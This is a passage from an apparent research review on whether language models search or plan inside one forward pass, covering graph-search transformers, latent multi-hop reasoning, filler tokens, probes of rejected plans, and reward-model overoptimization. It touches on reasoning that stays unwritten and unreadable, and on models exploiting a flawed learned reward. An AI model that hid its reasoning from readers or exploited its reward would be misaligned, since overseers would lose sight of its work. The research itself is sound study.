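Some searches fit into one forward pass much better than others. In the maze, passing the scores back to the start takes seven comparisons: four at the last junctions, two at the junctions before them and one at the start. One walker making one comparison at a time needs seven steps. Four walkers need only three, because comparisons at the same level don't depend on each other. More walkers wouldn't reduce the number further, because each level's comparisons depend on the results from the level beyond it.

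Within one layer, a transformer can work on many options at once, using different token positions, attention heads and parts of its internal state. Considering fifty possible rhymes may therefore take no more layers than considering one. But when each step needs the result of the one before, every step takes at least part of a further layer. If a model had to compose a whole line word by word to judge each rhyme, every word would add to this chain of steps.

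Moving to the next token does not extend the chain either, because attention at any layer reads what the layer below produced at earlier positions. If layer 40 of 64 first computes "rabbit" at the line break, later words can use that result only in layers 41 to 64. The Sokoban network does not have this limit, because it runs its stored state through the same layers again. A language model can return a result to its first layer only by outputting it as a token.

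*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) gives an algorithm for calculating an upper bound on the length of this unwritten chain. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a related measure, roughly the longest path through a model's computation that doesn't pass through anything a person could read. Across open models, their measure closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and it has grown slowly in recent years. Prompting and reinforcement learning don't change it. The measure is an upper limit on what a network could do, and a trained network may do much less.

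### Doubling the horizon with each layer

A network can look ahead far more than one step per layer by working on the whole problem at once. Suppose that every node in a graph has a list of the nodes one step away. Merging each node's list with the lists of the nodes on it extends every list to two steps. Repeating this extends the lists to four steps, then eight.

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their network receives a list of connections, a starting node and a target, and writes out a depth-first search. It moves to an unvisited neighbour as long as there is one, and otherwise goes back a step. They proved that for every k of 3 or more, some transformer with k layers can look ahead

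L = 1 + 2^(k−3)

steps before each move. The first layer arranges the connections into usable records, and the second collects each node's immediate neighbours. The next k − 3 layers double the range each time, and the last layer chooses the move. With 6 layers the horizon is 1 + 2³ = 9 steps, and with 10 layers it is 1 + 2⁷ = 129.

This lookahead checks only whether the target lies within L − 1 steps of an unvisited neighbour. If several neighbours qualify, the network takes the one with the lowest label, even when another is closer to the target. If none qualifies, it continues the ordinary depth-first search. Ma and Sojoudi point out that their rule guarantees neither the shortest path nor an exponential reduction in the number of moves.

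The theorem also proves only that suitable weights exist. The network in the proof can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, which a language model can't do, and its internal state has to grow with the number of nodes in the graph. The paper also proves a result about training, but only for a two-layer network that learns plain depth-first search, without the extra lookahead. The first layer is set by hand, and training changes only the weights that determine where the second layer attends, starting from carefully chosen values. All the training examples follow the same route through the same small graph, with the nodes relabelled each time. Under these conditions, an idealized form of gradient descent finds a procedure that works on every graph with that number of nodes.

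Small transformers sometimes learn the method of merging lists from training alone. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained networks to name the next node on the way to a goal. In randomly generated graphs, problems become exponentially rarer as the lookahead they require grows, and a network trained on such graphs did badly even on some lookaheads that had occurred in training, such as five steps. The researchers then generated graphs in which every lookahead up to 20 steps was equally common and simple rules of thumb didn't help. A six-layer network trained on these solved almost all new graphs.

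To find out how the network searched, researchers changed attention weights and parts of the input one at a time and worked out which operations affected the answer. The state at each node contained a set of nodes reachable from it, and successive layers merged these sets. The network didn't always merge the largest sets available, so its range grew more slowly than it could have. A network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 steps also managed 13 and 14, but nothing longer.

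As the graphs grew, the share of training runs in which an eight-layer network learned the method fell almost to zero. Larger networks did not reliably need less training, even on graphs of moderate size. Letting networks write out the search step by step reduced the number of layers they needed to a constant, but they were still hard to train on larger graphs. Saparov and colleagues concluded that standard training probably won't teach future transformers to search, although much larger models or a gradual progression from easy to hard problems might help.

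### The ceiling on learned depth

Saparov and colleagues trained models on a mix of short and long lookaheads. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked how many steps a model can learn without easier problems to practise on. They used path-star graphs and had the model output only the first node on the correct arm, so the Clever Hans cheat doesn't help. The branch factor b is the number of arms, and the depth is the number of nodes on each arm.

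Xu and colleagues trained each model on graphs of a single depth and never showed it the intermediate nodes during training. They tried 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms and counted a depth as learned if the model clearly beat chance with at least one of these arm counts.

| Model | How it learned the task | Greatest depth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | trained from scratch | 3 |
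| Qwen 2.5 7B | fine-tuned | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B and Qwen 3 8B | fine-tuned | 4 |
| Qwen 3 32B and GPT-4o | fine-tuned | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with written reasoning switched off | three examples in the prompt | 7 |

The models fail abruptly as depth increases. Qwen 3 32B was almost perfect at a depth of five with four or five arms, but performed at chance at a depth of six. Adding layers did not help the small transformer, which still stopped at a depth of three even with 32 layers. Ma and Sojoudi's formula would give Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, a horizon of more than 10¹⁸ steps. The number of layers therefore can't explain why these models stop so early.

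Larger models improved more in breadth than in depth. The small transformer failed on graphs with ten arms even at a depth of three, while all the fine-tuned language models solved them. Yet GPT-4o, which solved ten arms of three nodes each, failed on two arms of six nodes each, even though that graph has only 13 nodes instead of 31.

To find out how the small transformer chooses an arm, Xu and colleagues looked at the attention from the last token before the answer. They defined a backtracking ratio:

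backtracking ratio = attention to connections on the path between centre and target / attention to all connections,

with both quantities added up over all layers. If the network spreads its attention evenly, the ratio is 1/b. At a depth of four, where the transformer failed, the ratios were 0.49, 0.34, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.10 for 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 arms, which is almost exactly the even share. At a depth of three, the ratio was well above the even share on the graphs it solved with three or more arms. The lower layers attended to the target, and higher layers attended to connections closer and closer to the centre. With two arms the ratio stayed near one half even when the transformer succeeded, possibly because it could check one arm and infer the answer by elimination.

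"Backtracking" in this ratio's name means tracing the path back from the target, whereas in most search algorithms it means abandoning a failed attempt and returning to an earlier choice. Tracing the path back involves no failed attempts, since each node on the way leads to only one new node, so a high ratio doesn't indicate revision. Like Huang and colleagues' networks, the transformer goes straight to the correct arm. Brinkmann and co-authors (2024) reported similar backward chaining in a transformer trained to find paths through trees.

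The attention patterns are only correlational evidence, but the mistakes of the fine-tuned language models fit the same explanation. When Xu and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5 7B on graphs deeper than those it had trained on, 95% of its wrong answers were nodes further out on the correct arm. We would expect this if the model traced back from the target and ran out of steps before reaching the centre.

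### Finding a procedure and carrying it out

The models could carry out longer chains than they could learn directly. Some models trained at a depth of five did better than chance at depths up to eight, but models trained at six, seven or eight learned nothing, because training gives no credit for a partly learned trace.

Xu and colleagues then trained the models to write out the path from the target, one node at a time. The language models learned to solve graphs with a depth of 20 within about 20 training updates. For the small transformer, the researchers then removed the written nodes from the training answers one by one, until only the final answer remained. After this training, the small transformer could solve two-arm graphs at a depth of six without writing out the path, twice its previous limit, but it still failed on most graphs with more arms.

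Other training signals raise the limit further. In *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?*, Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found that small language models could solve 15 to 18 steps on the same graph task when training supervised each intermediate step, and up to 31 with longer training and fewer arms in the graph.

These results also help explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks could look 20 steps ahead. Xu and colleagues argue that the networks learned a procedure from the short problems in their training data and could extend it to longer ones. This agrees with Frydenlund's view that path-star training fails because it includes no easier version of the task. But it only partly answers Saparov and colleagues' pessimism. Their networks struggled to write out a search with wrong turns as the graphs grew, and that is much harder than writing out the only path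 back from a target.

Ordinary text lies between the two kinds of training. It mixes easy and hard lookahead, which should help a model build up a procedure gradually, but long lookahead is probably as rare there as in Saparov and colleagues' random graphs. Language models might therefore learn a few dependent steps and not many more. The rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku needs only a few, from a sound to a word and from that word to a phrase that leads up to it. Depth limits are compatible with this kind of planning and with a quick comparison of "rabbit" and "habit", but they make it much less likely that the model tries out complete lines before it writes the first word.

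### Unwritten steps in frontier models

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, January 2026) tests dependent steps with questions about facts that models can already recall. One question is which element's atomic number equals the age at which Tesla died. The model has to find the age before it can look up the element, and it must answer without writing out any reasoning.

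| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did clearly better than chance with four steps. The Gemini figures are less certain because Google provides no setting that turns off the model's reasoning. Greenblatt started the model's answer and marked it wrong if the response contained any reasoning, but some hidden reasoning may have gone undetected.

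Models do much better when they can recall the facts in parallel. When asked to add two such facts, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.7% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89.0%. Greenblatt then asked for the name of the element whose atomic number equals such a sum. Accuracy fell to 7.3% for Opus 4.5 and 36.0% for Gemini. The two sets of questions used slightly different facts, but most of the drop probably comes from the extra step, which can't start until the model has the sum.

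Performance also depends on how well the model recalls facts. When the prompt contained tables of all the necessary facts and repeated the problem, Opus 4.5 correctly answered every two-step and three-step question and more than 75% of four-step questions. A model that fails three-step questions about general knowledge may therefore still have enough layers for three steps.

For the Gemini results in the table, Greenblatt put the numbers from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. These filler tokens contain no information about the problem, yet they raised Gemini's accuracy from 46% to 60% on two-step problems and from 18% to 34% on three-step problems. Filler gives the model more positions to compute in, but it can't carry a result back to the first layer because the prompt fixes the tokens in advance.

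In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) examined what open models do at the extra positions that filler tokens provide. On short chains of equations, filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61% in DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% in Kimi K2. It also raised accuracy from 31% to 46% in Kimi K2.5, a model trained to reason in writing, when the researchers suppressed its written reasoning.

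They then applied the network's output stage to the states in earlier layers to see which number each state came closest to producing. The intermediate results appeared in the same order as without filler, from lower layers to higher ones, but were spread over many positions. To test whether the model uses these results, the researchers copied the values stored at the filler positions from one problem into another. The first problem's answer typically rose from 236th to 15th place among the candidates for the next token, so the stored values do influence the answer, although the model gave that answer in only 6% of cases. The extra positions seem to make each step more reliable without making the chain longer.

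In its 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reaches a similar view of its own models, saying that computation over filler "must be almost strictly parallel". Anthropic also found that the model's time horizon in mathematics was much longer when it could write down its reasoning. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to solve the problems that the model solves half the time.

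Few-step reasoning has improved faster than depth has grown. Accuracy on two-step questions rose about sixfold from GPT-4 to Gemini 3 Pro, while depth, as measured by Sheffield and colleagues, increased only slowly among open models. Recent models probably use their layers better than earlier ones did. The step counts here come from models released by early 2026, so later models may manage more steps.

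### Search carried out in writing

When a model writes a token, the next forward pass takes that token in at the first layer, so every layer can use the result it expresses. A 64-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can therefore carry out a chain of computation up to 64,000 layers long. Each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, but that is enough to record a node in a graph or a word such as "rabbit". Saparov and colleagues cite a proof that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine, a general model of computation, if it is allowed to write enough intermediate steps.

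Writing also lets a model revise. It can list several rhymes for "grab it", draft a line for each and discard the ones that sound forced before it answers. The text stores the candidates and the model's judgments, so the whole search doesn't have to fit into one pass.

Researchers have trained models to generate the steps of a search. Searchformer (Lehnert et al., 2024) learned from recorded steps of A\* searches. Stream of Search (Gandhi et al., 2024) trained a language model on searches written out as text, including their mistakes and dead ends.

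A model that can write down a search still has to decide where to look next, and *Transformers in the Dark* (Kim, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tests that decision separately. The model explores a hidden tree in which only a few of the end points carry a reward. Each time it visits a node, it learns which nodes lie beyond it and receives a rough estimate of the reward to be found there. It then picks any node it has seen but not visited. An outside program generates and scores the options, so the model only chooses among them. The test measures the best reward the model finds within a limited number of visits.

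Kim and colleagues proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can follow several standard strategies for this task, including one similar to the tree search in Leela. A fixed number of layers is enough because the text already lists the earlier visits, so each pass has to choose only the next one. They also trained transformers from scratch to imitate these strategies, with some success on trees deeper than those in training.

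Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model, did no better than a program that picks the next node at random. With its reasoning mode switched on, it did worse. Fine-tuning it on records of good searches improved its results considerably. For this model at least, the difficulty was poor use of the scores it was given, not a lack of passes, since it could write at length before each choice.

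## Which parts of a search algorithm have been found in language models

Qwen3-8B chose poorly in a written search, but this is weak evidence about what happens inside a forward pass, where a network may have some parts of a search and lack others. The table compares a language model writing a rhyme with the two kinds of explicit algorithm. NeuroLogic A\*esque represents forward lookahead decoding, and Hafez and POINTER represent backward generation and insertion.

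"Shown" means a program's written steps include the part, or researchers demonstrated it by changing a model's internal state. "Suggested" means the evidence fits but has another plausible explanation. "Absent" means the design rules the part out, and "untested" means the rhyme studies of Claude, Gemma, Llama and Qwen did not settle the question by experiment. A score here is an estimate of how well a possible ending would work.

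| Part of a search | Forward lookahead decoding | Insertion or backward generation | Language model writing a rhyme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Candidates | Shown: several next words, each with a trial continuation | Absent for the rhyme, shown for the other words if the program uses a beam | Shown in Claude 3.5 Haiku: "rabbit" and "habit" |
| Score | Shown: estimated chance of reaching the rhyme | Absent for the rhyme | Untested |
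| Passing information back | Shown: the estimate changes the next word | Shown: the rhyme is an input to the words before it | Shown in Haiku, suggested in open models |
| Commitment | Shown: one word at a time, with the rhyme last | Shown: the rhyme first | Suggested: one word leads, but others remain possible |
| Revision | Shown for the plan, absent for written words | Absent in Hafez and POINTER, shown in the Levenshtein Transformer | Untested for the plan, absent for written words |
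| Extra effort on harder cases | Absent: the same horizon every time | Suggested: the number of rounds varies, perhaps only with length | Untested |

Most of the resemblance to search comes from the candidates and from the planned word's effect on the words before it. But a network can represent two possible answers without comparing them. The difference between representing answers and comparing them is easier to see in path-finding experiments.

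### Information about a path not taken

Ustaomeroglu and colleagues trained small transformers to find paths through graphs. Each graph contains two correct paths from the start to the goal, sharing only those two nodes. It also contains at least one decoy, a path of the same length that begins at the start but never reaches the goal. The model reads the connections in random order and may answer with either correct path. The researchers asked whether the model's states before it answers also contain information about the correct path it doesn't write.

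Those states consist of about 590,000 numbers for a typical short-path problem. A compression network, trained to reconstruct the states as well as it can, reduces them to one of 256 codes. Another network reduces each path to one of 512 codes. The researchers then count how often each pair of codes occurs together and calculate the mutual information:

I(A; B) = Σ p(a, b) × log [p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b))], summed over all pairs of codes a and b.

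This is zero if the two codes are independent, and it grows the more knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The final measure is the information about the unused correct path divided by the information about the decoy. The table gives this ratio, with the share of problems the model solved in brackets.

| Training | Short paths (two nodes between start and goal) | Long paths (four nodes between) |
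| --- | --- | --- |
| Next token only | 7.60 (92%) | 1.45 (60%) |
| Several tokens at once | 6.29 (88%) | 1.82 (85%) |

All four ratios are above 1, so the states contain more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy. The drop from 7.60 to 1.45 is hard to interpret because the researchers calculated the two figures differently. There are too many possible long paths for one set of codes, so for long paths they measured the information about each node separately and averaged the results.

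The ratios don't show that the model compared the two correct paths. Both are the same length and either counts as correct, so the model would gain nothing by comparing them. Unlike them, the decoy doesn't connect to the goal, so a model could produce a high ratio without ranking any paths. A network that works backwards from the goal would mark the nodes on both correct paths and never reach the decoy. The path-merging method that Saparov and colleagues found, which stores the set of nodes reachable from each node, would also separate the correct paths from the decoy.

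On short paths, the states before the answer contained more information about the second node after the start than about the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that this may be because the model works back from the goal. They used mutual information only to compare settings, not as a direct measure of planning. They also did not test whether changing the information about the unused path would change the answer.

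Sion gave Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google, the rules of a small graph and had it choose between two actions that led to different rewards. Sion examined whether the model's state just before its answer identified a node on the route it had reason to reject and did not choose.

The first version of this task had only two nodes at the relevant depth, one on each route. A probe could therefore appear to detect the rejected plan when it detected only the chosen one, because the other node could be identified by elimination. In exploratory tests, elimination gave the right answer for both graphs in a matched pair 82% of the time, compared with 69% for a probe aimed directly at the unchosen node.

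Sion then added a fork to each route, with one branch leading to a reward and the other to a dead end. In matched pairs of graphs, Sion swapped the two branches on the unchosen route while keeping the best action the same. The probe compared the model's state just before the answer with its states at the branch names. In the strictest version, the model read those names before the rules that differed, so only the state before the answer could encode which branch led to the reward.

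For the unchosen route, the probe picked the right branch 52.1% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance (50%). It was right 75.6% of the time for the chosen route, so the probe can detect this kind of information. Accuracy for the unchosen route rose to 70.3% when the differing rules came before the names. Information about the unchosen route may therefore stay mostly where the model read about it instead of moving to the point of decision. These results are exploratory, and the figures for the two routes come from different sets of graphs.

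The model could still have compared the routes, because that requires only the value of each route, not the names of its nodes. A simple probe could accurately read the difference between the two rewards from Gemma's states. This difference is closer to a score than anything in the rhyme studies, but the rewards are printed in the prompt, and Sion did not test whether Gemma uses the difference to choose a route.

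### Future steps in block stacking

Language models also represent later steps when they solve Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about rearranging piles of coloured blocks. *Unlocking the Future* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned two seven-billion-parameter models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, to write the shortest series of steps, counting picking up a block and putting it down as separate steps. The models solved 61% and 63% of the hardest problems, which had six blocks and took six steps.

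The researchers trained probes on 400 of the solved problems to predict the colours in later steps. At the first step, the best probe predicted the colour in the sixth step with 51% accuracy, compared with about 17% for a random guess among six colours. Accuracy rose as the sixth step came closer. But the prompt describes the goal, and a block on top of a pile in the goal is a good guess for the last move. The probe might have used this clue instead of a stored plan.

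Men and colleagues also tested whether earlier steps help with later ones. They blocked attention to the colours in all the previous steps, then made one step visible again. Restoring only the second step raised the probability of the correct sixth step by 0.24. They conclude that the model is not greedy, since a second step chosen without regard to the future should not help with the sixth.

That conclusion is too strong. The second step also records which block has moved, and a greedy model needs that record to determine the blocks' current arrangement. The test shows that the model uses its history, which any method of solving the puzzle would require. Each test problem also has only one shortest solution, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model evaluates alternatives.

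### Extra effort on harder cases

A search usually takes longer when good options are hard to find. A language model runs every layer for every token, but it could leave many layers almost idle on easy problems and use them fully on hard ones.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested whether Llama 3.1 uses deeper layers for harder problems. They skipped one layer at a time, measured how much the updates in later layers changed, and used the results to calculate an average depth for the layers that mattered. This average did not increase with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of steps in questions about linked facts. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* also reports no increase with difficulty, and none in models trained to write long chains of reasoning.

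*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) translated the states in intermediate layers into predictions and found that models reach answers to easier tasks in earlier layers. On multiple-choice questions, early layers promoted all the valid options and later layers selected one. On one set of exam questions, the leading option kept changing from layer to layer. This looks like a search that gathers candidates, revises its preference and then chooses. But the prompt lists the options, and the leading answer may change simply because the model hasn't yet worked out enough to favour any of them.

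The two kinds of study measure different things. The answer to an easy question may become readable early even though the remaining layers do as much work as usual. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found that, on questions about family relationships, some fine-tuned models did not reach plausible answers any earlier when the questions were easy, yet their use of the early layers to combine information varied with difficulty. A model may also represent a problem's difficulty without doing more computation on harder problems. *Probing the Difficulty Perception Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a simple probe could read the difficulty of mathematics problems from a model's final state.

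Hanna and Ameisen come closest to measuring effort in a lookahead task. When Qwen-3 models correctly wrote "an", features representing the upcoming noun accounted for more of the influence on the article than they did for "a", the default. The models relied more on their plan when the default would have been wrong, but this doesn't show that they considered more options.

### Why writing the constraint first is the closer match

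NeuroLogic A\*esque generates and scores new trial continuations before choosing each word of a line. No experiment has shown a language model repeatedly scoring continuations in this way.

Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the last word of a line of verse before writing the line. The planned word "rabbit" influences the phrase "like a" that comes before it, much as POINTER chooses words to fit in front of a required one.

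The position test on Haiku, in which injecting "green" worked only at the line break, is another reason to prefer this comparison. A program that estimated the future again at every word, from the text alone, would soon correct a disturbance at the line break. In the one poem tested, the disturbance lasted until the rhyme, as we would expect if the model selects an ending once and later positions look it up.

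Unlike POINTER, Haiku does not have to keep the planned word, and in random samples it often ends the line with a different one. A closer match may be the simplest system that Mou and colleagues tried in 2015, an ordinary left-to-right model that received the required word as an extra input at every step but did not have to output it. Haiku seems to supply its own version of this input by storing a word at the line break, where later positions can attend to it.

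The comparison doesn't hold for most open models. In Ma and Rui's tests, only Gemma-3-27B relied on the line break. The preparation that Maar and colleagues found seems to cover mostly the last few words, so the other models may largely improvise.

### Scoring many endings at once

A good objection to this argument is that a network could score dozens of rhymes in parallel within a few layers, in which case researchers looking for repeated trial continuations would find none. A\*esque runs continuations one after another because it uses only the probabilities that the language model returns, but the network itself doesn't have that restriction.

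Attention is well suited to selecting items that meet a condition. An attention head compares a query at the current position with a key at each earlier one and gives more weight to positions whose keys match. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) identifies heads in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that use this comparison to pick items from a list. When the task is to find the fruit, the query encodes "is a fruit", and the heads attend to the one item that matches.

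To test this, the researchers took the queries from a prompt that asked for a fruit and inserted them into one that asked for a vehicle from a different list. The model then selected the fruit from the new list. The swap worked in 86% of tests on types of object, and still worked in about 80% when the list contained seven other items. The list supplies the candidates, the match between query and key scores them, and the attention weights select among them, all within one layer.

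With the same heads, the swap worked in only 4% of tests when the criterion was that a word rhymes with another. Other heads might handle sound, but these results don't show that any do. The items were also already in the prompt, each at its own position, whereas Haiku has to produce its candidates and represents both at a single line break.

A filter also does less than a search requires, because it can check whether "habit" rhymes with "grab it" but not whether a sensible line about a carrot could end in "habit". *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann et al., 2024) reports that a small network trained to find paths through trees does look ahead, but only by one step. It identifies the nodes that come next and checks whether they are dead ends. It also traces several parts of the path in parallel at different token positions and joins them at the last position.

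These results make parallel scoring plausible for rhymes, but they are not evidence that it happens in that case. The model's use of the planned ending to choose later words still resembles constraint-first writing more than A\*. How the model selects that ending is less certain. It could compare "rabbit" and "habit" by how well a line could lead to each, or it could just have learned which word usually appears with carrots.

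### Experiments that would tell a search from a shortcut

Four experiments could separate these explanations.

| Experiment | If the model searches | If it uses a learned shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Add a candidate ending | It wins only if a good line can lead to it | It wins if its signal is strong enough |
| Change only the score | The choice shifts among the same candidates | There is no separate score to change |
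| Block the first plan midway | A new ending appears, and the next words adapt to it | The model falls back on a stored alternative, or the line fails |
| Use a constraint absent from training | Lookahead still works if the model understands the constraint | Lookahead weakens or disappears |

A researcher could add a candidate by injecting "bandit" at the line break, about as strongly as the model normally represents "rabbit", and repeat this with first lines that suit a bandit well or badly. Lindsey and colleagues ran a cruder version, injecting "green" and "rabbit" into 25 poems. The injected word usually won even when it broke the rhyme. This favours the shortcut, unless the injection was strong enough to override a real comparison.

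*Neural Chain-of-Thought Search* (2026) describes an explicit search over a model's reasoning. At each paragraph break, a program tries several ways to begin the next step and scores the internal state that each one produces. It then draws one with probability proportional to exp(score / τ), where τ controls how random the choice is. Giving brevity more weight in the score makes the program more likely to choose shorter reasoning, without changing the candidates.

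Changing the first line of a couplet isn't enough to show that a language model scores candidate words as a search would. A line about a cigarette would favour "habit" in a search, but a learned association between cigarettes and habits would have the same effect. Researchers would have to find the score inside the network and change it there.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues came close to this with Claude Opus 4.6, though not in poetry. The user asked for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt gave a reward for even ones, and the model almost always answered with an even number. The researchers took a description of the model's state at the end of that line, changed "reward" to "penalty", and steered the model with the difference. Odd answers were then more common than under random steering.

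The edit changed the value of an option without naming a new answer, so it avoids the main objection to the "mouse" experiment. But a model that treats the reward as an instruction to write an even number would react the same way without scoring any candidates. A stricter test would offer several options with different rewards, gradually change the model's internal representation of one reward, and check whether the choice changes when that reward exceeds the highest of the others. The filter-head experiment also changed the criterion while keeping the candidates fixed, but that criterion separates items that match from items that don't, without estimating the consequences of choosing them.

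Blocking a model's plan partway through a line would test whether it can form a new one. Haiku's switch to "a powerful habit" in the middle of the line is a partial version of this test, but "habit" was already active at the line break, so the model may only have fallen back on its second candidate. Researchers could suppress both candidates and look for a third ending that becomes active before the model reaches the rhyme. Or they could leave the internal states alone and insert a written word that makes both endings unsuitable.

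Nainani and colleagues report that Gemma-2-2B did not recover when they disrupted its plan for a coding task. The model had to write a program that arranges a list of digits into the largest possible number, and a feature for "sort" was active before it wrote its first line of code. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model began with a variable for the maximum instead, never sorted the digits, and produced a program that failed the tests. A search would ideally have found another working solution, but the model is small and suppressing the feature may have damaged more than the plan.

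**Using an unfamiliar constraint.** The prompt could introduce an invented dialect in which certain words rhyme that do not rhyme in English, then ask for a couplet. An explicit method such as Ctrl-G needs only a list of the permitted endings, with no new training. Graph tasks partly test whether learned lookahead can adapt in this way. On those tasks, Saparov and colleagues' network could look only slightly further ahead than in its training, but an invented rhyme changes the kind of constraint instead of the distance.

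Researchers would first have to check that the model can tell whether finished couplets follow the new rule. If it can but doesn't prepare for the new rhymes as it does for familiar ones, its lookahead depends on rhymes it learned in training. If it prepares for both equally well, it has not simply memorised which endings go with which sounds, although it could still have learned a more general shortcut.

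## What optimization pressure is and what it does to a flawed score

If a language model scored candidate endings and chose the highest-scoring one, the result would depend on how good the scores were and how strongly the model favored high scores. Optimization pressure is the strength of that selection, compared with sampling that ignores the score. A program that prints a random line of verse applies no pressure, one that prints the highest-scoring of two lines applies a little, and one that prints the highest-scoring of a million applies a lot.

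*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives an early measure of optimization, based on the fraction of all possible outcomes that rank at least as high as the one achieved. If only one outcome in a million ranks that high, the process has achieved log₂(1,000,000) = 19.9 bits of optimization. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that this shows how hard a result is to find, not how good it is, and that a result that is much harder to find may be only slightly better.

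Any such measure needs a default to compare with. For a search over a language model's outputs, the default is what the model would write under ordinary sampling. Training also applies pressure, but it does so by changing the network's weights so that outputs score higher. In the earlier example, reinforcement learning raised the share of the model's texts that begin with B from 30% to 72%. When the trained model writes by ordinary sampling, nothing selects among its outputs. If a program draws 16 texts from the trained model and keeps the best, that search adds its own pressure. Outputs can therefore reflect strong selection during training even if the network never compares options.

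### Best-of-n sampling

The simplest search draws n texts independently, scores each one and returns the highest-scoring. This is best-of-n sampling. The usual measure of its pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability q(y) of each text after selection with its original probability p(y):

D = Σ q(y) × ln(q(y) / p(y)), summed over all texts y.

The divergence is zero if selection changes nothing. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and one bit is 0.69 nats.

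For best-of-n, the result depends only on n. Let u be the share of the model's texts that score lower than a given text. For a text drawn at random, u is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The winner's u is below some value only if all n draws are below it, which has probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the probability density at u by n × uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the winners gives

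D = ln n + (n − 1) × (average of ln u) = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

because the average of ln u among winners is −1/n. This comes to 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. Once n is large, each doubling adds about one bit.

The derivation assumes that the same text practically never comes up twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which researchers had often used as if it were exact, is only an upper limit on the divergence. In the paper's example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the worse one only if all n draws produce it, which has probability 1/2ⁿ. The divergence never exceeds ln 2, or one bit, however large n becomes.

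A choice between "rabbit" and "habit" is limited in the same way. If the model would otherwise write each equally often, always choosing the better one takes one bit, compared with up to 2.65 bits for best-of-16. If the odds are unequal, the number of bits depends on which word is chosen. After "His hunger was like a starving", Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote "rabbit" 81% of the time and "habit" 19%. Always choosing "rabbit" would take 0.3 bits, and always choosing "habit" would take 2.4 bits.

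### When the best-scoring translation is empty

The score can be the probability that the model itself assigns to a text, and beam search tries to find the text with the highest probability. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built a search that is guaranteed to find that text. Adding words to a text can never raise its probability, so the program can abandon any partial translation that is already less probable than the best complete translation found so far. The search is too slow for ordinary use, but they ran it on 2,169 sentences, translating from English to German.

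The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the sentences. Exact search had a BLEU score of 2.1, while beam search with a beam of ten had a score of 30.3 and never returned an empty translation.

Short texts have an advantage because every further token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. If a good 20-token translation has a probability of 0.7 at each token, its total probability is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. An empty translation with a probability of 0.001 scores higher. This fault hardly matters under ordinary sampling, which would return the empty translation only once in a thousand attempts, but exact search would return it every time.

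Beam search hides the fault by discarding the empty translation too early. At the first step, it compares the empty translation's probability of 0.001 with the probabilities of one-token beginnings, which are usually much higher. By the time the probabilities of the longer texts have fallen below 0.001, the empty translation is no longer on the beam. With a beam of ten, the search missed the most probable translation for 57.7% of the sentences, and the output would have been worse without these misses. Wider beams missed it less often but produced translations that were worse because they were too short.

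Better models reduce the problem without removing it. The strongest model Stahlberg and Byrne tested still gave the empty translation the highest score for 25.8% of sentences. Requiring translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence did not help much either, because many came out only slightly longer than that.

Exact search was harmful only in combination with the score's bias towards short texts. On about half of the test sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne restricted it to translations of the same length as the human reference, and it scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for a beam of ten. A program would not normally know the right length in advance.

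### Learned rewards that help and then hurt

People can't rate millions of outputs, so developers train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers and use its score in place of human judgment. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as selection on such a score gets stronger. They used a large reward model in place of people and treated its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's labels for pairs of answers, selected answers by the smaller models' scores, and then checked the true reward of the selected answers.

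The true reward first rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising. For best-of-n, the true reward followed

R = d × (α − β × d), where d = √D.

α measures the initial benefit and β the harm. The reward peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. Since D is the square of d, the whole benefit is gone at four times the pressure that gives the best result. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. Reward models with more parameters or more training data generally gave better results.

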